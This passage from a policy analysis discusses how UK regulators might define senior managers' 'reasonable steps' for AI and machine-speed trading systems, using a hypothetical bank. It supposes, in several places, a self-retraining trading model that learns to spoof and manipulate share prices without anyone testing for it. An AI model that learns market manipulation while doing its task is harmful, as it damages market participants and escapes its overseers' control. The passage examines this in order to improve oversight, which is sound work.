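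Managers can tighten a limit just to appear in control. A cut from £10 million to £8 million has no practical effect if the system has never held more than £3 million. A cut to £2 million in a turbulent week is much more convincing evidence of control if the desk objected that it would lose £30,000 of profit. The investigator should also count how many limits the same people raised.

Developers who know that their manager needs a refusal on file can submit a version nobody wants for the manager to reject. A refused version can also return a few days later with a new version number and the same test results. The investigator therefore needs to compare what the manager refused with what went live. Developers may also withdraw a poor version after the manager asks a few awkward questions, so a manager who has never refused a deployment isn't necessarily weak. Larkfield should keep a record of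 those withdrawals.

How much the system traded between the start of a fault and the stop is a more useful measure than the number of stops. A monitor could raise that number by halting the system a minute before the market closes, or just after a hard limit has already blocked it. The measurement has to start with the fault, because otherwise a monitor who ignored an alert for five minutes would look quick. Some stops should also turn out to be false alarms, because if every stop was justified, staff were probably waiting too long.

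Questions recorded in minutes are perhaps the easiest evidence to stage, since someone can write both the question and the answer before the meeting. An entry such as "The head of trading challenged the model's assumptions" proves very little. Minutes are better evidence if they record that the head of trading asked what the system would do without the vendor's news score, that nobody knew, and that the release moved from 4 May to 18 May for an extra test. An investigator can then look for that test in the developers' files and check its date.

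Any of these signs would become worthless as evidence if it were made a target. If Larkfield demanded two refusals a quarter, it would get them whether or not they were warranted. A bank that runs one frozen forecasting model under tight limits might have little to refuse or stop for two years, so an investigator who finds few interventions in the file should look at the drills before concluding that nobody was in control.

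### When a sound decision turns out badly

Suppose Larkfield's developers test a new version in 40 simulated markets before its release in May 2027. In two of them, the system cancels far more orders than usual. The developers trace this to an unrealistic group of simulated traders. The head of trading approves the release, but halves the maximum order size and commits to freezing the model if live cancellations pass 40%. In September the system manipulates the price of a small company's shares through a pattern nobody had thought to test for, without cancellations ever passing 40%.

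Knowing the outcome makes it harder to judge the decision fairly. By 2030 the two simulations look like a warning that the head of trading ignored. In an experiment that Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski published in 1995, about three-quarters of the participants who judged the risk in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify a precaution. Most of those who knew the flood had happened thought it was negligent not to have taken that precaution.

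The legal test is what was reasonable at the time, as the Tribunal applied it in *Pottage*, but an investigator can apply that test only by finding out what the manager knew. A page written in May 2027 would help a great deal. It should record the two bad results, the developers' explanation, why the head of trading didn't freeze the model, and what would make them reconsider.

The record should also state how likely the senior managers thought manipulation was. A single breach would not show that an estimate of one in 20 was wrong. But if they gave 40 separate risks those odds and ten of them happened, when we would expect about two, the investigator would have good reason to doubt their judgement.

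The date has to be credible, so Larkfield should store the page where nobody can alter it and add any corrections as new, dated entries. A memo that the head of trading writes a week after the breach may be honest, but by then they know what happened, which could affect their account.

A dated page doesn't excuse a careless decision. If a competent manager would have asked for another round of tests, the page may help the regulator prove that this manager didn't. The undertaking to freeze the model was also risky. If cancellations had reached 43% in July and the head of trading had left the model running, the investigator could have used that undertaking against them. Because cancellations stayed below 40%, the head of trading can show that they recognised the risk, limited it and kept to a condition they had set before anyone knew the outcome.

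## Why regulators have not written a definition

The FCA and PRA can't define reasonable steps in the strict sense, because the test is in an Act of Parliament and only Parliament can change it. They can publish guidance on how they will apply it, as the FCA did in 2017. They could add to that guidance for trading systems that learn or act at machine speed, but so far they have not.

Neither regulator appears to have explained why it has not defined "reasonable steps" for AI trading. Their stated reasons concern AI in finance generally. Lawyers' commentary and the regulators' own procedures suggest several other reasons, which the regulators have not confirmed.

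### The reasons regulators give

The FCA's main reason is how quickly AI changes. In early December 2025 its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, again ruled out AI-specific rules because the technology changes "every three to six months". According to BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025), he also said the FCA would intervene only over "egregious failures that are not dealt with". In a June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi went further and predicted that legislation "will never keep up". He still expected some areas to need detailed rules, but said traditional rule-making would no longer work in others. He didn't say which group includes trading, although he expected AI agents to support trading in wholesale markets and wanted accountability to remain clear.

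Rapid technological change is a good reason not to write rules about a particular technique, since firms may have abandoned it by the time the rules take effect, but a weaker reason not to describe what a manager should do. The FCA's 18 considerations date from 2017. At the pace Rathi cites, the technology has changed between 19 and 38 times since then, yet the considerations are still in use because they describe how managers behave.

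One of Rathi's own examples also shows why slow legislation is a poor reason to hold back guidance, which the FCA can issue without Parliament. Buy now, pay later, a form of credit that shoppers repay in instalments, took about six years to come under FCA regulation, but he said the FCA did not wait that long to intervene.

The FCA also says that its rules are technology-neutral. This helps because a firm can't escape a duty by relabelling its software, and nobody has to decide whether a simple statistical forecast counts as AI. But RTS 6 already singles out algorithmic trading, and guidance could be based on a property of the system without specifying the technology. For example, it could cover any trading system whose behaviour can change without anyone changing its code. That would include Larkfield's Sunday job, whether or not the bank called it AI.

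A third reason is the FCA's view, reported by Lewis Silkin, that its current framework already provides the foundation for responsible use of AI. The framework does establish who is responsible. Larkfield's head of trading, for example, already answers for the Sunday job. But the existing texts don't specify how often someone has to approve a model that keeps retraining. The FCA itself seems to have thought there was more to say. In December 2025, BCLP reported that the FCA had told MPs that guidance on audit trails and on keeping a human in the loop was likely in 2026. The FCA eventually covered human oversight in the October examples.

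Finally, the FCA says firms differ too much for one approach. That is a good reason to avoid fixed numbers, but regulators can instead specify what a firm must decide and what it should consider, as RTS 6 does for risk limits.

### Other likely reasons

A list of steps could become a safe harbour, protecting anyone who follows it whatever else they did. The FCA has promised not to act over behaviour it considers in line with its guidance. If that guidance called for 30 days of simulation, a manager might run all 30, ignore an alarming result on day 29 and still claim protection. A list could also encourage box-ticking. A firm told to test its kill function every year might do so on a day with very little trading.

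These are sensible worries, but careful wording would help. Guidance could treat each step as a starting point and give no protection to a manager who knew of a problem and did nothing about it.

The FCA may also be reluctant to restrict its own enforcement. Guidance would restrict the FCA more than it would restrict managers, because following guidance gives a manager some protection, but departing from it is not in itself a breach. The effect would still be limited, because FCA guidance doesn't bind the PRA, the Upper Tribunal would apply the Act, and the FCA can revise its guidance for later conduct.

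No case has been decided under the duty of responsibility, which makes guidance harder to write because the regulators can't cite a tribunal's view of what was enough. But the FCA had no such case in 2017 either, and it still published 18 considerations. It now has more material to draw on, including the PRA's findings about Carlos Abarca's reliance on a supplier and both regulators' criticism of Citigroup's limits.

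Policy on AI has also focused on retail customers. Lewis Silkin described the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for those customers, as central to the FCA's approach. In December 2025 BCLP thought firms still used AI mainly for tasks such as marketing and client communications, and not for core banking or trading decisions. The retail focus and the limited use of AI in trading probably explain the lack of a trading example better than anything the regulators have said. They don't explain why regulators have said so little about reasonable steps in general, since the manager of a mortgage business would also benefit from guidance.

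Since 2023 both regulators have had a secondary objective to support economic growth and competitiveness. BCLP connects the FCA's position on AI with government pressure to prioritise growth. Mondaq describes the strategy as "mid-Atlantic", with fewer detailed rules than the EU but more emphasis on existing duties than the US, and reports that the FCA expects this to set the UK market apart. Growth is an argument against expensive duties, but it can also be an argument for clear ones, because a bank may decide not to use a useful system if its managers don't know what would protect them.

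Regulators also receive conflicting requests. Linklaters (2026) warned that new standards would overlap with existing rules and that firms would effectively have to treat AI guidelines as rules. In the same month, Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that legal experts had called on the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings.

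A firm needs a definition of "reasonable steps" less than its senior managers do, because it values flexibility and can usually survive a fine, while a manager may lose their career. Firms and their trade bodies write most consultation responses, so regulators probably hear more from firms than from managers.

### What the silence costs

The first drawback is excessive caution. Suppose Larkfield's forecasts get worse without retraining, which costs the bank an average of £5,000 a week. A nervous head of trading who freezes the model for 12 weeks costs the bank £60,000, and the freeze may not prevent any problem that comparing versions would have missed. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is. Firms have been slow to let AI agents execute trades, but fear of personal sanctions is only one possible reason, and some of that caution is surely wise.

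Firms also end up with different practices. In its 2025 review, the FCA found that trading firms handled changes to their algorithms quite differently under the same rules. A head of trading who moves between two such firms could find that a precaution their old employer considered essential is unknown at the new one.

The most serious drawback of leaving the term undefined is that managers may first learn the standard from an enforcement case. Two years passed between Citigroup's mistaken order and the notices that explained what its London desk had lacked, and Abarca's case took five. At the pace Rathi described, AI would change between four and 20 times in two to five years. If it changes too fast for guidance, which regulators can revise in months, it also changes too fast for managers to learn the standard from enforcement. The first manager sanctioned would be punished before the standard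 was clear, while others could learn from the case. If that manager settled, no tribunal would have checked whether the regulator's interpretation of the standard was right.

Rathi's remark about "egregious failures" reduces this risk a little. But he was speaking for the FCA, not the PRA, and a conference remark would be weak protection under another chief executive in 2030. It is also unclear what dealing with a failure means when it is over in 26 seconds. Presumably he meant that firms should put things right afterwards, which would help a manager more if the system had failed once than if it had been going wrong for weeks.

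### The cyber guidance as a test

For years regulators made a similar argument about cyber-attacks, which also change quickly. In 2014 Andrew Gracie, a Bank of England executive director, said that "detail prescription is not going to work", according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Cybersecurity not just an IT issue but a regulatory one too*.

The regulators have since moved towards guidance in stages. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE FCA and PRA joint publication effective practices cyber response and recovery* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the Bank, the FCA and the PRA published effective practices for responding to cyber attacks, drawn mainly from large firms. In May 2026 the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA warned firms about attacks using the most advanced AI, but their joint statement (2026) was "not intended to introduce new expectations". On 19 November, a month after the FCA's AI examples,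 the regulators proposed formal guidance on cyber resilience.

Seven of the draft's eight chapters set out outcomes that firms should achieve in areas such as governance, detection and recovery, with examples of how to achieve them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) explains that the draft creates no new rules and is deliberately not tied to any technology. Firms would measure themselves against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security.

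Some of the guidance is specific. The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026) reports that firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch without backups that an attacker may have damaged. According to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), boards should receive figures on unpatched weaknesses, and firms should settle who can make decisions during an attack, even when information is incomplete or changing. The expectation about who makes decisions could apply to a trading desk almost word for word.

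Rathi explained the draft cyber guidance by saying that "firms have asked us for clarity about what good cyber resilience looks like" (LBC, *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow*, 2026). Firms have asked for similar clarity about AI. The regulators intend to use the cyber guidance in supervision and enforcement, so A&O Shearman expects it to become a reference point for judging whether senior managers took reasonable steps.

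It is hard to argue that regulators can't give guidance on fast-moving risks, because they have done so for AI-assisted cyberattacks. A&O Shearman reports that attackers can use AI to turn a newly published software fix into a working attack within hours. The regulators' guidance describes results that firms will need whatever the next attack looks like.

The same package also includes separate papers on cyber risks from AI and from quantum computing, which could break current encryption. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that these papers set no supervisory expectations because the technology moves so fast, and that the regulators plan to update them periodically. So the regulators will give guidance on outcomes, but they still offer only examples of practice on AI itself.

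Machine-speed trading needs both lasting guidance and examples. A firm needs a hard limit on total exposure whichever model it uses, so lasting guidance could include that expectation. Advice on how to test a reinforcement-learning program for collusion might be out of date within two years, so it would be better as an example.

Cyber guidance was probably easier to write than guidance on AI trading would be. The regulators could build on an established framework, and firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026 alone. AI trading has no comparable public record of failures. The cyber guidance is still a draft, with comments due by 26 February 2027, and firms may persuade the regulators to remove some of the detail.

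### Regimes that say more

Other countries' rules are easier to compare if we apply them to one case. Larkfield's Sunday job releases a model version that nobody has looked at, and on Monday it starts spoofing. The head of trading approved the retraining process a year earlier and has not reviewed it since. Could we tell from each country's rules whether that manager took reasonable steps?

Australia comes closest to a statutory definition. Its Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023 covers banks, insurers and pension trustees, and requires senior people to take reasonable steps to prevent material breaches of certain laws. Under the Act, those steps include having:

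- appropriate governance, control and risk management;
- safeguards against inappropriate delegation;
- appropriate procedures for finding and fixing problems.

They also include responding appropriately to actual or suspected breaches.

The word "include" means a manager can't treat the list as complete. The delegation point may suit AI better than the FCA's equivalent, which concerns a delegate's competence and seniority. An Australian regulator could simply ask whether it was inappropriate to leave a changing model unreviewed for a year, and Larkfield's head of trading would probably struggle to defend that. But the list relies heavily on the word "appropriate", and the Act doesn't specify how often the model should have been reviewed. A specialist trading firm that isn't a bank would also fall outside the regime.

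The United States is much more specific about controls. The SEC's 2010 market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to block orders that would push total exposure past pre-set credit or capital thresholds, and individual orders that exceed price or size limits. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, with limited exceptions. It must also review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

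That would settle whether the firm needed a hard limit, as it did for Knight Capital, but it wouldn't settle Larkfield's case, because each spoofing order could be within every threshold. Like the annual self-assessment, an annual certificate can't cover versions released later. The chief executive signs it, and may know less about the Sunday job than anyone on the trading desk.

A separate provision, in the US Securities Exchange Act, lets the SEC sanction a supervisor personally for failing reasonably to supervise another person who broke the law. It includes a kind of safe harbour for supervisors who followed the firm's procedures and had no reason to think that others weren't following them, provided those procedures could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the breach. American regulators have worked with this safe harbour for decades, which weakens the argument that any safe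 harbour would make enforcement impossible. But the provision applies only if "another person" committed the breach. A model is not a person, so the SEC would have to find an employee whose own conduct broke the law.

EU law has no general equivalent of the duty of responsibility, although Ireland adopted a similar one in 2023. The EU wrote RTS 6, but the UK still uses substantially the same controls, so RTS 6 adds little to the UK rules. In January 2024 ESMA announced that national regulators would jointly examine firms' pre-trade controls, after Citigroup's error had disrupted European share prices. Such work can reveal weak limits, but it doesn't define a manager's personal duty.

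The AI Act would not supply the missing definition, because its detailed duty of human oversight covers only high-risk uses. In finance, these are limited to assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance.

The code of conduct of Hong Kong's securities regulator requires a firm that trades electronically to make at least one of its approved officers responsible for the overall management and supervision of the trading system. The firm must also test its algorithms before use, review them at least annually and take foreseeable extreme markets into account when designing them. In Larkfield's case, the code would make it fairly clear who had to answer questions. A manager who had done nothing for a year might also have missed the annual review. But if the manager had completed that review in January, the code would give no guidance about the version released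 in June.

Singapore's central bank has gone further on AI itself. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on managing AI risk for all financial institutions, covering oversight by boards and senior managers, inventories of AI systems and controls throughout a system's life. The proposal suggests that a regulator facing the same pace of change can at least try to write such guidelines, though it isn't evidence that they work. Because the guidelines are general, a head of trading would still have to decide how they apply to a model that retrains every week.

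None of these regimes specifies when a retrained model needs fresh approval, so copying any one of them would not answer the UK's main question. The UK already has many of the same controls, but it could still adopt Australia's open-ended list and Hong Kong's requirement for a named officer for the trading system.

### What a usable definition might contain

Guidance could apply to any trading system that acts too fast for a person to review each decision, or whose behaviour can change without anyone changing its code. No regulator has proposed the steps below, which set no fixed numbers and leave each firm to choose and justify its own.

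| Expected step | Larkfield's version | What would still need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Make one senior manager answerable for the whole system, including retraining and bought parts | The head of trading | Whether that person has enough time and help |
| Set a hard limit on total exposure, assuming that nobody intervenes | £10 million of shares | Whether £10 million is too much |
| Decide in advance which changes need fresh approval | Compare each version's trading with that of the last approved version | How large a difference to allow |
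| Test for prohibited conduct as well as for faults | Simulated markets with traders whom spoofing could fool | Whether the simulated traders are realistic |
| Let the person on duty stop the system without permission, and measure how long it takes | Unannounced drills | Whether 20 seconds is fast enough |
| Record what the manager knew and what nobody had tested | A dated page with each approval | How much detail to include |

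A manager could take a different step if it gave at least as much protection and they recorded the reason. Following all six steps would count strongly in a manager's favour, but it would not protect someone who knew, or should have known, about a problem and did nothing.

These steps would do more to resolve the spoofing case than any of the foreign regimes would. If Larkfield had no rule for deciding which retrained versions needed approval, the head of trading would be in a weak position. If the new version had passed the comparison and the conduct tests, the regulator would have to show that the tests were inadequate or that the manager had missed a warning.

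The last column of the table replaces "reasonable steps" with narrower terms such as "realistic traders" and "fast enough". Critics could fairly say that these terms are uncertain too, but they raise questions that experts can answer with evidence. For example, two people who disagree about a £10 million limit can check how quickly the bank could sell the shares, whereas they have no similar check if they disagree about whether a manager was careful in general.

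A harder objection to answer is that a definition would protect managers best against failures everyone already understands, while the particular danger of a learning system is that it may find a new one. Suppose 40 banks follow the same six steps and run similar tests, and their systems all learn a form of manipulation that the tests don't cover. Every manager would have the same defence, even though all the banks had missed the problem. Without a common list, a few banks might have tested differently, and one might have found the manipulation and warned the others.

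The exception for what a manager should have known seems worth keeping because it would stop the worst abuse of the list, though it would also bring back some of the uncertainty that the definition was supposed to remove. Managers would gain a good deal of certainty about ownership, limits and stopping the system, where the Knight and Citigroup cases show what can go wrong, but much less about misconduct that a system learns on its own. Regulators probably can't offer more certainty about such misconduct until someone knows how to test for it reliably.
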